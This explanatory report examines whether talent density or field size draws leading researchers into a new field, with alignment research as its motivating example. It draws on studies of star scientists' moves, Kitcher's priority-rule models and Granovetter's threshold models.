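# Does talent density or field size attract top researchers to a new discipline?

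## What do talent density and field size mean, and how is their pull measured?

Leading scientists gather in some subjects and university departments and are almost absent from others. One explanation is talent density, meaning that top researchers go where a large share of the people are already very good. Another is field size, meaning that they go where there are many people, and with them jobs, journals, students and readers. Famous subjects tend to have both, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. The founders of a new discipline should admit few people and choose them carefully if density attracts top researchers, but if size does, they should bring in as many people as they can and expect the leading names to follow. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, faces this choice in practice. It is still a small field and began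 to draw prominent mathematicians in 2026.

### Who counts as a star, and who counts as being in the field

A star scientist is a researcher in the top few percent of a discipline by output, citations or honours, though there is no agreed cut-off. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) uses the 5% most cited scientists in each discipline. *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2015), a study of evolutionary biology, uses the top 10% in each year, ranked by the number of papers they had published so far, weighted by citations. Some researchers use honours instead. Jin and colleagues cite case studies of Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, who are biomedical scientists funded by a large American charity, and of winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the John Bates Clark Medal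 in economics. A list of medallists is short and hard to dispute, but it omits excellent researchers who never won and can't be used in a subject without a major prize.

A percentage also depends on the group it is taken from. To define evolutionary biology, Agrawal and colleagues started with the 15,256 articles published by the journals of four specialist societies between 1980 and 2008, then collected the 149,497 articles they cite. Those cited articles list 171,428 author names, of which 32,955 remained after the team dropped names with only one or two papers. Field size, meaning the number of people actively researching a subject, is therefore about five times larger if it includes everyone who signed a paper than if it includes only those with at least three. The choice also changes what "star" means, since a tenth of the smaller group is only about 2% of the larger one.

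Talent density is the share of stars among the people in a group or field or, more loosely, the average quality per person. If a study defines stars as the top 5% of each discipline, every discipline has a density of 5% by definition. Such a measure can compare topics within physics or departments within biology, but it cannot show that one discipline is denser than another. Measuring the density of a new discipline requires an outside standard, such as its members' records in their previous fields.

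The other problem is that citations partly reflect field size. A paper with 5,000 active readers can receive far more citations than an equally good paper with 50, so a discipline-wide ranking will tend to identify few stars in small subfields. Agrawal and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only citations from the four specialist journals.

### Density, size and the number of stars

Suppose field A has 50 people, 10 of them stars, and field B has 5,000 people, 100 of them stars. The table shows both fields and two ways field A might grow.

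| | People | Stars | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Field B | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Field A after 450 people join, 10 of them stars | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Field A after 450 people join, none of them a star | 500 | 10 | 2% |

A researcher who follows density picks A over B. One who follows size picks B, but so does one who wants to be among as many stars as possible, since B has ten times as many. Comparing A with B therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the number of stars.

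Growth can increase the number of stars in a field while lowering its talent density. If 450 people join field A and 10 of them are stars, the number of stars doubles but density falls to a fifth of what it was. The field becomes less attractive to researchers who came for the density and more attractive to those who wanted more first-rate colleagues. If none of the 450 is a star, the field is ten times larger but still has only ten stars. If leading researchers then started arriving, neither density nor the number of stars could explain it, and size would be the likely explanation. Real fields seldom grow in ways that separate these factors so clearly, so the evidence on this question is mostly indirect.

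### Changing department, changing field, choosing a first field

People use "attract" for several quite different decisions. A researcher can move to another institution and continue the same work, or change field, with or without changing employer. A student can choose a field for the first time.

Much of the research on stars concerns moves between institutions. It distinguishes incumbents, who were already in a department when a star arrived, from joiners, whom the department hired afterwards. Joiners keep their expertise, their journals and most of their collaborators. A move also requires a department that has a post and wants to hire the person, so where stars work depends on budgets and hiring committees as well as on their own wishes.

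Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, describe changing field as movement in "idea space". They point out that a professor can keep the same post, title, pay and colleagues while turning to entirely different questions. But switching requires learning new skills, finding new collaborators and sometimes finding a new institution. In their model, researchers switch only if the expected gain outweighs the difficulty of switching, so a visible flow of people into a field is a sign of a strong pull. The absence of a flow is much weaker evidence that there is no pull, since a moderate one would leave everyone where they were.

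Newcomers have less to lose because they have not yet invested in a specialty. They also know less about the available fields, and the supervisors and places open to them limit their choice. Partly because of these differences, Borjas and Doran analyse people entering mathematics separately from established mathematicians. Many other counts combine the two groups, usually by defining an entrant as anyone who publishes in a field or topic for the first time, whether a doctoral student or a professor with thirty years' experience.

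Evidence about one of these decisions does not necessarily hold for another. If a biologist changes universities to work beside a famous colleague, that is weak evidence that a famous convert will bring biologists into a new discipline. The word "near" can also mean different things. In *Which Peers Matter?*, also from 2015, Borjas and Doran separate three ways in which researchers can be close: they work on the same ideas, in the same place, or as co-authors. They suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed about whether strong peers help because each measured a different kind of closeness.

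### Why a cluster of stars does not prove attraction

Finding many stars in one place is easy. Explaining them is harder, because at least three histories would leave the same cluster behind.

The stars may have come because other stars were there. This is attraction, one form of sorting, the general term for strong researchers ending up together because they choose, or are chosen for, the same places. Or they may have become stars after they arrived, through good training, good equipment or help from colleagues. Economists call it a spillover when one researcher's presence or work raises another's output. A department can have many spillovers without attracting anyone. To help tell the two explanations apart, a study has to rate researchers on what they had done before they arrived. The yearly ranking that Agrawal and colleagues use makes this possible because it counts only work from preceding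 years.

The remaining possibility is that all of them responded to something else, such as a good problem, a new instrument or a large amount of funding. Borjas and Doran give an example from economics. Between 2000 and 2008, many macroeconomists studied the "Great Moderation", the apparent taming of booms and recessions. The financial crisis then probably sent many of them to look for more fertile subjects. Someone counting researchers in 2010 might have concluded that eminent economists were following one another into the study of crises, when each could have been reacting to the same news. This explanation is the most awkward of the three for a new discipline, because a promising problem attracts both the first stars and the later crowd, and the stars then appear to have caused growth that would have happened without them.

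### Comparisons over time and natural experiments

Researchers usually account for a common cause with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that had some event with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose a well-known physicist joins a small field, and the number of new people entering it each year rises from 20 to 30. Over the same period, yearly entry into a similar field that no such figure joined rises from 20 to 26, perhaps because universities everywhere are hiring. The estimate of the physicist's effect is the difference between the two rises, 10 minus 6, or 4 people a year.

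The calculation is reliable only if the two fields would have grown similarly without the physicist's move. Researchers check whether the fields grew similarly in earlier years. Similar growth supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since the physicist may have joined because the field was about to grow quickly. Jin and colleagues, who use the method to study scientific prizes, therefore present their results as statistical relationships and make no claim about causes.

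A natural experiment partly removes this doubt. It is an outside event that changes who is present for reasons unrelated to research. *Which Peers Matter?* lists several that economists have used: the flight of leading scientists from Nazi Germany, the unexpected deaths of star biologists, and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

After 1992 more than 1,000 mathematicians, roughly a tenth of the total, left the former Soviet Union, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Hardly anyone had foreseen this, so American mathematicians had not chosen their specialties with the newcomers in mind. Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and was unusually strong in particular areas. Americans in those areas suddenly had many new colleagues and rivals, while Americans in other areas were barely affected. Borjas and Doran compared how the two groups changed their research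 topics after the influx, using American Mathematical Society records that place every paper in one of 73 fields. This is another difference-in-differences comparison, but here neither group caused the event being studied.

Even the émigrés' arrival partly reflected choice, because American universities hired some of them to add people in certain fields, and those fields might have been growing anyway. Borjas and Doran therefore measured each field's exposure by how all Soviet mathematicians, including the great majority who never left, were distributed across fields before 1992. American demand had not shaped that distribution. *Which Peers Matter?*, their study of the mathematicians who stayed behind, had a similar problem, since the colleagues most eager to leave might have been unusual in other ways. There they used the share of each person's peers who were Jewish, because a history of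 antisemitism gave Jewish mathematicians a stronger motive to emigrate.

These studies are the most convincing of their kind, but they don't fit the present question perfectly. Most of them measure whether the people left behind published more or less, which is evidence about spillovers and not about where anyone wanted to go. *Cognitive Mobility* is more relevant because it records who changed topic. But the Soviet influx made the fields the émigrés joined larger and denser at once, so the effects of size and density are hard to separate. The émigrés raised the number of mathematicians in the United States by only 1.1%, while their earlier papers amounted to 3.4% of American output, so the average arrival had published about three times as much as the average American. The death of a star separates the two better, since it lowers density and the number of stars but leaves the size of a field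 almost unchanged.

### How "talent density" became a management phrase

The phrase "talent density" became popular through business. In 2001 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, laid off about a third of its staff, as Fore (2026) recounts in *Reed Hastings says he learned why companies aren't families after laying off*. The company went from 120 people to 80, which left it with less talent in total but more per employee. *No Rules Rules* (2020), by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the business scholar Erin Meyer, describes the lesson and defines talent density as talent per employee. This definition is about average quality, so density can rise without a single good person being added.

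Hastings published Netflix's internal culture slides in August 2009, according to the company's *Sharing Our Latest Culture Memo*. The commentator Bailey, in *A Team, Not a Family*, credits them with spreading the phrase "talent density" outside the company. Fortune's *The Netflix Playbook* (2009) reported that the slides advised hiring ever-higher performers as a company grows, to keep growth from turning into chaos.

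That claim is about output, as is most of the book's case. Hastings and Meyer argue that two merely adequate people in a team of seven use up the managers' time and lower the quality of discussion. They also make a claim about attraction, that the adequate pair drive ambitious colleagues to quit and that a firm with dense talent is one "everyone wants to work for". Netflix is a poor test of this second claim. The company also set out to pay slightly more than a candidate could earn anywhere else, so pay may account for much of the attraction. It was also sorting applicants. Hastings told SHRM, for its article *Tough Love at Netflix*, that the company had released the slides "to allow job candidates to self-select".

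In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains his earlier claim that talent density beats talent mass. He compares a company of 100 excellent, committed people with one of 1,000, of whom 200 are excellent and the rest are random employees of big technology firms. The larger company has twice as many excellent people at a fifth of the density, but he would still choose the smaller. He mostly argues that the smaller company would get work done more easily, because people who trust one another need fewer rules and spend less time on internal politics. He mentions attraction only briefly, saying that talented people are inspired by seeing others like them and agreeing with Fridman that "A players" want to see other A players around them. He offers this as a thought experiment and a manager's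 impression, without data.

Both men were also talking about companies, which can control their own density. Netflix tells its managers to let go of anyone they would not fight to keep, and Anthropic slowed its hiring as it neared a thousand people. Nobody has that control over a research field. A funder can refuse a grant and a department can refuse a post, but field A's ten stars cannot stop 450 people from starting to publish on its subject.

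## Why might a top researcher follow density, or size, or avoid both?

A leading researcher who joins a small, dense field can expect to learn from the people there. Good colleagues notice errors early and know which approaches have already failed. Much of this comes up in conversation, so it depends on who works nearby, and density roughly measures how likely a nearby colleague is to be good. A newcomer could learn more in total from a field with 100 stars among 5,000 people, but would have to find the stars first.

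Strong colleagues also improve a researcher's reputation, because outsiders can rarely judge a specialist's work directly and so judge partly by the specialist's colleagues. This helps a young researcher far more than a Fields Medallist, whose reputation is already secure. It therefore better explains why good researchers follow a star than why the star came. In their model of recruitment, Agrawal and colleagues make the related assumption that hiring a star makes a department more attractive to other strong researchers.

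A large field has more jobs, funders and readers, and its members can share equipment that no small group could afford. A top researcher with a permanent post may not need another job, but their students will. In a field of fifty people, those students may find no department willing to hire them and few reviewers able to assess their grant applications.

### The priority rule and crowding

The main argument against joining a large field comes from the priority rule, under which scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) explains in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that everyone else working towards the same goal loses out, however close they were. He argues that the rule distributes researchers efficiently when society would gain little more from a second success.

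Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows how competition for credit can spread researchers across different methods. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guesswork and model-building. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and nobody solves the problem if that method fails. Chemists who want to win a prize also consider how many rivals they would have. Suppose n people use a method and their joint chance of success is p(n). If each is equally likely to be the winner, each has a p(n)/n chance of the prize. Kitcher compares this to a lottery in which every extra ticket lowers the value of the others.

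The same arithmetic applies to a choice between fields. Suppose 100 people in one field have a 0.9 chance between them of making a major discovery, and 5 people in another have a 0.2 chance. Each person's expected share of the credit is 0.9/100, or 0.009, in the large field and 0.2/5, or 0.04, in the small one. An ambitious researcher should choose the small field, even though it will probably not produce a major discovery, unless a discovery in the large field would be worth more than about 4.4 times as much. It could be, because a large field has more readers to admire the result.

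The advantage disappears as people switch. Kitcher shows that if both methods are already close to their best possible chance of success, researchers end up divided roughly in proportion to those chances. With 100 researchers and chances of 0.6 and 0.3, about 67 choose the better method and 33 the other, and everyone can expect about 0.009 of the reward for success. The better method has twice as many users because it is more promising, and only the crowd keeps more people from joining. An observer might wrongly conclude that the numbers attract people.

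### When a field is too small

These figures are for methods with which a few people can make progress. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. With these, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. His formula is P(3x² − 2x³), where P is the best possible chance and x is the number of people divided by the number needed to reach P.

Suppose a new method would have a 0.3 chance of success with 20 people working on it, but all 100 researchers use an established method with a 0.6 chance. Each researcher then has a 0.006 chance of being the one who succeeds. Anyone who switched alone would have a chance of only about 0.002, so nobody switches. If five people switched together, each would have a chance of about 0.009, and others would then gain by following one at a time until about a third of the researchers had switched. Kitcher suggests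 that laboratory directors can get such a move started because their students move with them. On this account, a star with a large group is a more useful recruit than an equally brilliant researcher who works alone.

In this example, each arrival raises everyone's expected credit until the field has 15 people, and lowers it after that. Size therefore attracts researchers to a very young field but deters them from joining a mature one.

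Crowding may also lower the quality of the work. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, and researchers rush them for fear of losing the race, so quality suffers. This gives a top researcher who wants to work carefully another reason to avoid crowded subjects. But *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the priority rule can fail to move people away from such subjects.

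### When one entrant is much better than the rest

Kitcher's model leaves out differences in talent. Suppose each field has one star, who is ten times as likely as any colleague to make the discovery first, and the chance that someone in the field makes it is still 0.9 in the field of 100 and 0.2 in the field of five. The star's expected share of the credit is 0.9 × 10/109, or 0.083, in the large field and 0.2 × 10/14, or 0.14, in the small one. The small field is still 1.7 times better for the star, compared with 4.4 times for a researcher no more talented than the others. Crowding matters less to stars because most of their colleagues are not serious rivals. A star more than about 23 times as likely as any colleague to make the discovery first should choose the large field.

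However, a star may also improve a field's chances. The large field's chance is already 0.9, so it has little room to improve. If the star doubled the small field's chance to 0.4, their expected credit there would be 0.29, about three and a half times their expected credit in the large field. The best reason for a star to choose a small field is therefore the belief that they can greatly improve its chances.

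The expected credit of the other four members of the small field would fall from 0.04 each to 0.014, or to 0.029 if the star doubled the joint chance. They would break even only if that chance reached 0.56. The priority rule alone therefore predicts that a star will discourage ordinary researchers from entering, unless the star's work opens up new problems for them to solve.

It also gives stars a reason to avoid one another. A star who joined four equally strong people would have one share in five instead of 10 in 14. To make up for this, the joint chance would have to be about 0.71 instead of 0.2. Strong colleagues might achieve that on a hard problem. But scientists in the same field often compete for credit, while colleagues in a company share the profits of a success, so density has a drawback in science that the management version of the idea leaves out.

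In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) dispute Strevens's account, arguing that individual scientists decide whom to credit. If they tend to credit the more famous of two rivals, the star's share is larger than these calculations suggest, and the case for staying away from a star is stronger.

### Thresholds and the first person to move

Under the priority rule, rivals eventually make a field less attractive. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied the opposite case, where a decision becomes easier as more people make it. He applied the idea to strikes, migration and the spread of innovations, but his main example is a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then joins too.

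In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, so changing one person's threshold would reduce the riot from 100 people to one.

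The same could happen to a new field if 100 researchers were interested but each wanted to see enough others join first. Suppose the first to join is a star whom the rest count as ten people. If their thresholds match those of the crowd that stopped at one, ten of them have thresholds of 10 or less, and all ten now join. Together with the star they count as 20, which brings in everyone with a threshold of up to 20. Each round adds about ten more until all 100 have joined. Counting the star as two people would have been enough to close this gap, but counting the star as ten would work even if none of the others would join a field of fewer than ten.

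This is the clearest case for recruiting a star first, if two conditions hold. The star has to be willing to go first, since one who would join only after fifty others arrives too late to help. Most potential recruits also have to give the star extra weight. Granovetter tested a weaker kind of influence, in which people gave more weight to friends than to strangers. In computer simulations of the crowd that had stopped at one rioter, this rarely produced more than five to ten. A famous scientist reaches more people than a friend does, but a physicist's fame may carry little weight with biologists.

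Much can also depend on luck in this model. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25 and followed a bell curve. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 was equally common. Just over half of those crowds would produce one rioter or none. If fields grow this way, one that never took off may have had almost as much support as one that did.

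Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given. In the simple version of his model described here, nobody leaves because too many others have come, but a researcher who cared about density might leave once ordinary researchers followed the star.

### Leaving because of dissatisfaction

A researcher may also change field because the old one has become frustrating. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross develop this idea in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), comparing new research programmes to social movements, in which people organise to pursue an idea despite resistance from colleagues. Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) quotes their four propositions. A movement is more likely to begin when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources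 such as funding, jobs, rare equipment and prestige, and if its members have regular contact with potential recruits. Members must also present their ideas to match the concerns of people already in the area.

On this theory, the founders come to a new field because they are unhappy where they are, and their status helps them act on that. The field has neither density nor size to attract them. Size matters later, when jobs and money determine whether others can afford to follow. Personal contact matters too, and *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the theory, lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments as the places where it happens. A star who controls one of these can recruit people directly, which may matter more than the star's fame.

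According to the commentary, Frickel and Gross mostly list favourable conditions and say little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the theory was still under development and needed more comparative studies, because single cases cannot establish a general pattern. Complaints are easy to find in hindsight, since most eminent researchers dislike something about their field. A convincing test would compare the people who left with equally critical colleagues who stayed.

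### Pay given up for research freedom

Dissatisfied researchers may mainly want the freedom to choose their own problems and publish the results. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) estimated what this freedom is worth to biologists by surveying 66 of them, many finishing postdoctoral fellowships, who had received 166 research job offers in total. Strong candidates tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide any trade-off between the two, so Stern compared offers made to the same person. Employers that allowed publication offered about 25% less pay. The difference disappeared when he compared salaries across people without this adjustment.

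The biologists also ranked their own job offers. Offers with a better research environment, which Stern interprets as access to strong colleagues, tended to rank lower for pay. This is some evidence that scientists will give up money for density. Offers with more choice of projects also tended to rank lower for pay, but Stern found no comparable drop in pay for advanced equipment, one of the attractions of a large field.

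The salary estimate is fragile, however, because it depends on the fewer than 10% of offers that did not allow publication. When Stern excluded academic jobs, the discount became smaller and only marginally significant. Stern (2004), the published version, still reports lower pay at research-oriented employers. But his subjects were about 34 on average and looking for permanent jobs. An established star can often choose problems and publish freely already, and so would gain less freedom by moving.

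A top researcher who wants freedom might choose a small field, where fewer established people decide which questions are respectable, or a large one, where someone turned down by one funder can try another.

### What each theory predicts

| Explanation | What one should observe if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Learning from colleagues | Stars join small fields with strong members, and fewer come as the average quality falls |
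| Reputation by association | Younger researchers follow stars more readily than other stars do |
| Jobs, funders, readers and equipment | Stars arrive after posts and grants increase, even if no other star has moved |
| Competition for credit (Kitcher, Strevens) | Entry slows as a field fills up, and ordinary researchers avoid topics that a star dominates |
| Thresholds (Granovetter) | Entry is slow for years, then rises suddenly after one well-known person joins |
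| Dissatisfaction (Frickel and Gross) | The founders are already eminent and criticised their old field before they left |
| Research freedom (Stern) | People accept lower pay to choose their own problems and publish the results |

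## Does hiring a star draw other strong researchers to a department?

Universities often spend heavily on a famous scientist in the hope that other good people will follow. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) tested whether this happens in evolutionary biology, using essentially the same articles as in their 2015 study. They followed 140 American and Canadian universities from 1980 to 2008. They counted everyone at a university who published on evolution as one "department", even people employed in chemistry or computer science. These departments had about 26 scientists on average.

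Stars are again the top 10% in each year by citation-weighted papers. They produced about six times as much a year as other scientists. Arrivals include only stars who moved to a department, not scientists who became stars while already there. Agrawal and colleagues looked at the first star to arrive at each department from 1985 onwards. Of the 140 departments, 106 hired a star, at different times, and 34 never did, so the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison.

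### Better recruits, but hardly any more of them

After a star arrived, a department's output per scientist rose by 46%, not counting the star's own work. The average output of scientists already there did not change. The gain came mainly from scientists who joined, whose average quality rose by 64%. Their quality began to rise a year after the star came, and the department's output was still higher eight years later.

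The measure of joiner quality uses only papers published before each person joined, so it excludes any later spillover from the star. Most joiners weren't students, and the median joiner had already been publishing elsewhere for 9.7 years.

Departments recruited only 2.8% more people in the three years after hiring a star than in the three years before. Their talent density rose, but their size barely changed, so growth in size cannot explain why stronger researchers came.

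Agrawal and colleagues also classified scientists as related to the star if they had cited the star's work before the star arrived. About 9% of incumbents and 6% of joiners had done so.

| Group | What the study measures | Change after the star arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Related incumbents | Output per person | +96% |
| Unrelated incumbents | Output per person | −16%, not statistically significant |
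| Related joiners | Quality before joining | +417% |
| Unrelated joiners | Quality before joining | +53% |

The percentage increases for related scientists are high partly because those scientists started from almost nothing. Average quality rose by about five citation-weighted papers among related joiners and about four among unrelated ones, a much smaller difference than the percentages suggest. Related incumbents gained only about 0.12 of a citation-weighted paper per person a year. Once the researchers allow for papers written with the star, the 96% falls to about 31% and is no longer statistically significant.

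The improvement in unrelated joiners is more surprising. They had never cited the star, so few can have joined to learn the star's methods. Perhaps the star's reputation made the whole department look better. But a department could also recruit better people in other areas just by hiring fewer of them, as the same study's model shows.

### A model of recruitment

The model assumes that a department hires the best applicants it can get and that good colleagues attract better applicants. The department starts with the strongest applicant, so each further hire is a little weaker. On the star's topic, the quality of the marginal hire, who is the last and weakest person the department takes, equals

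φ₁₁(1 + s)A₁ + φ₁₂A₂ − β₁H₁

A scientist's "record" below means their citation-weighted papers to date. The values are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Combined record of the department's scientists on the star's topic, before the star comes | 100 or 500 |
| s | The star's record as a share of A₁, so that sA₁ is the star's own record | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| A₂ | Combined record of the department's scientists on other topics | 100 |
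| φ₁₁ | How strongly colleagues on the star's topic attract applicants on that topic | 0.4 |
| φ₁₂ | How strongly colleagues on other topics attract those same applicants | 0.1 |
| H₁ | Number of people the department hires on the star's topic | 4 |
| β₁ | How much quality falls with each further hire | 5 |

The star has a record of 50 in both cases. In the weaker department, where A₁ is 100, the marginal hire's quality without the star is 40 + 10 − 20 = 30. Hiring the star raises A₁ to 150 and the marginal hire's quality to 60 + 10 − 20 = 50. In the stronger department, where A₁ is 500, the marginal hire's quality rises from 190 to 210. Both departments gain 20 points, which is φ₁₁ multiplied by the star's record, but this is an improvement of two-thirds for the weaker department and about a tenth for the stronger one.

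The departments in the study were often small enough for one person to make a large difference. On average, a star arrived with a record equal to 29% of the whole department's.

The model also fixes the total number of posts, so a department that hires more people on the star's topic must hire fewer on others. Suppose the weaker department was also hiring in an unrelated area, where the marginal hire had a quality of 30 and each further hire lowered quality by 5. The star makes the department slightly more attractive to these applicants too, which adds 5 points. To get the best recruits overall, the department should move 1.5 posts to the star's topic, on average, which leaves the marginal hire at a quality of 42.5 in both areas. In the unrelated area, that is a gain of 12.5, of which 5 comes from attraction and 7.5 from hiring more selectively. The 53% rise among unrelated joiners is therefore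 weaker evidence of a star's general appeal than it first seems.

A₁ and A₂ are totals, not averages, so in this model five newcomers with records of 10 each would attract applicants exactly as well as one star with a record of 50. The model explains why a star helps with recruitment, but it gives no reason to think density matters more than size. The data don't show which matters more either, because a department's total and average quality rise together when the number of scientists stays about the same.

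### Which departments gained most

As the model predicts, departments outside the top 25 gained most. The study's estimates imply that output per scientist rose by about 76% there and did not rise in the top 25. The quality of joiners rose in both groups, by roughly 217% outside the top 25 and 55% inside it, though the second figure is only marginally significant. The researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only members of the National Academy of Sciences, the American honorary society, as stars, though that check covered only 37 scientists. Having a member was associated with better joiners at lower-ranked departments but had no detectable effect at the top ones.

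Outsiders may also learn more from a star hire when they know little about the department. Applicants already know that a leading department is good, so one more famous name changes their opinion very little.

Part of the difference in output may arise because the study ranks departments by their output in the year before the star arrived. Some departments therefore made the top 25 because of an unusually good year, and their output would probably have fallen anyway. Incumbents' output in the top 25 did fall by about 46%, which is hard to attribute to one new colleague. The ranking is less of a problem for joiner quality, since one good year's output is a poor predictor of who will apply next.

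### Did the star cause the improvement?

A star may choose a department that is already improving, or a large gift may pay for both the star and the later recruits. Agrawal and colleagues therefore made three further checks.

They looked at the ten years before each arrival and found no sign that output or joiner quality was already rising. They also checked developmental biology at the same universities, a subject with similar administration but different research questions. A general increase in a university's funds should have helped that subject too, but it did not improve when a star arrived in evolutionary biology. When they accounted for grants from the main American government funder of evolutionary research, the estimated rise in joiner quality was 67% instead of 64%.

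These checks would miss a plan to strengthen evolutionary biology in particular that began with the star's appointment, because it would leave no earlier trend and have no effect on developmental biology. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a star might also negotiate extra posts, or even the hiring of particular people, as a condition of coming. Those arrivals would show little about how other researchers respond to a star. Agrawal and colleagues treat their results as only suggestive of the size and nature of the effect.

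Evidence from departures gives some support to the idea that stars draw other strong researchers. The quality of new recruits fell by about 45% after a star left, and Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that the dismissal of leading scientists in Nazi Germany also damaged later hiring. But a declining department might lose both its star and its appeal to applicants, so with ordinary departures, as with arrivals, it is unclear whether the star's move caused the change in recruitment.

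The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers let each department follow its own trend over time, the estimated rise in output per scientist fell from 46% to 22%, while the rise in joiner quality grew from 64% to 180%. An earlier version of the study, *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014), covered 255 departments and reported rises of 26% in output and 68% in joiner quality. It also included a test that predicted star hires from the number of stars elsewhere who seemed likely to move, given their career stage and past ties to the region. The main results held in this test, but the published article does not include it.

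### Other fields and countries

Evolutionary biology is a single subject with small teams. McHale, Harold and colleagues (2022), in *Stars as catalysts*, looked for similar effects in 27 fields in Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand. Their stars were in the top 5% of their field by citations, counting only scientists who worked in those three countries. They found 81 first arrivals of stars who stayed at least four years, or until the data ended.

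Four years after a star arrived, the department's output, excluding the star's own work, was 12% to 25% higher, depending on the method. The output of scientists already there rose only about 5% relative to similar scientists at departments that had not hired a star. Better recruits could explain the rest, but so could more recruits or fewer departures, because the 12% to 25% increase is in total output. The study did not measure the quality of the scientists who joined, so it supports the recruiting explanation only indirectly.

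The overall result came mainly from Denmark. Irish departments showed no effect, and those in New Zealand were already improving before their stars came. These differences between countries may be due to chance, since there were only 19 first arrivals in Ireland and 24 in New Zealand.

McHale and colleagues estimated a smaller gain when they counted only the most eminent stars, whose work received at least three times the world average of citations for their field, and a larger gain for stars who had published their first paper no more than 20 years earlier. They suggest that younger stars expect to stay longer and so have more reason to build ties with local colleagues, while the most famous already have collaborators around the world. Few stars meet the highest citation threshold, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives universities some reason to prefer a rising researcher to the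 most famous one available.

### What makes the stars themselves move

The studies of star hires cover what happens after a star agrees to come. *The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) examines the earlier decision about whether to move, using the careers of 10,051 American researchers. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation concerned with regional science and technology policy, most of them qualified through heavy funding, citations, patents or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The team added winners of certain awards to include more early- and mid-career researchers.

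Ganguli (2016), in *Why Do Scientists Move (and Why Should We Care)?*, reports that elite scientists were less likely to move when their nearby peers were strong, and more likely to move when peers at distant institutions were strong. The research team counted only moves of at least 50 miles, far enough that the scientist probably changed home as well as employer. Peers were collaborators or people who worked on similar ideas, and those within 50 miles counted as nearby. The team used peers' publications and funding to judge the quality of the scientist's surroundings.

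This is direct evidence that stars consider where other good researchers are. The effect of nearby peers also means that density helps a place keep its researchers, which studies of arrivals can miss. But publication and grant counts can rise either because there are more peers or because the peers are better, so these counts don't cleanly separate density from size.

The same professional factors predicted moves to higher- and lower-ranked institutions. According to SSTI, the researchers concluded that such moves were "driven by the desire to locate near higher quality peers", whatever the quality of the wider institution, so a small, excellent group at an ordinary university might attract a star. But the researchers inferred this motive from patterns of movement rather than asking the scientists. The finding also doesn't contradict the prediction that competition for credit keeps stars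 apart. Two rivals working on the same problem compete just as much from different universities, so they would lose little extra credit by sharing a department.

Practical matters can outweigh the attraction of colleagues. Scientists who published more were more likely to move, but those with recent grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, were less likely to. Ganguli suggests this may be because transferring a grant is costly. Azoulay and colleagues collected the birth years of the scientists' children and found that parents, especially mothers, seemed unwilling to move while a child was between 14 and 17. Moves became more common when the oldest child was 11 to 14, just before high school, and again when the youngest was 18 to 20. Moves over shorter distances, which need not disrupt a child's friendships, showed no such pattern. A star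 who turns down an offer may therefore still like the department, and may accept a few years later.

*The role of professional networks and institutional prestige*, a study of 172,000 authors between 1996 and 2020, finds that researchers' first career moves tend to follow their co-authors and even their co-authors' other collaborators. Personal ties may therefore be another reason evolutionary biology departments attracted better researchers after hiring a star. Some may have heard about a post through the star or someone close to the star.

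Money can attract strong researchers without a star. In a draft study of an Italian tax break for scholars returning from abroad, Creanza finds that the share of eligible people among new academic hires rose from 2% to 12.5%. These eligible hires were, on average, more productive than other new entrants. If a university raises pay when it hires a star, it could easily credit the star with attracting some researchers who came for the money.

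### One department's gain is another's loss

Agrawal and colleagues think their results fit a zero-sum interpretation better than the idea that star hires increase the total amount of science. Hiring a star mainly affected recruitment, rather than making existing colleagues much more productive, which would have increased total research. Most of the recruits already worked elsewhere, and when one department hires a stronger researcher, another loses that person or fails to hire them.

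The losses may be larger than the gains. Incumbents' output did not rise on average after a star arrived, but it fell by about 21% after one left. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the people left behind had come to depend on working with the star. SSTI disputes the zero-sum view, arguing that knowledge and innovation grow when elite scientists move, but its summary gives no measurements. The gain to related incumbents is better evidence for SSTI's view, although few incumbents were related.

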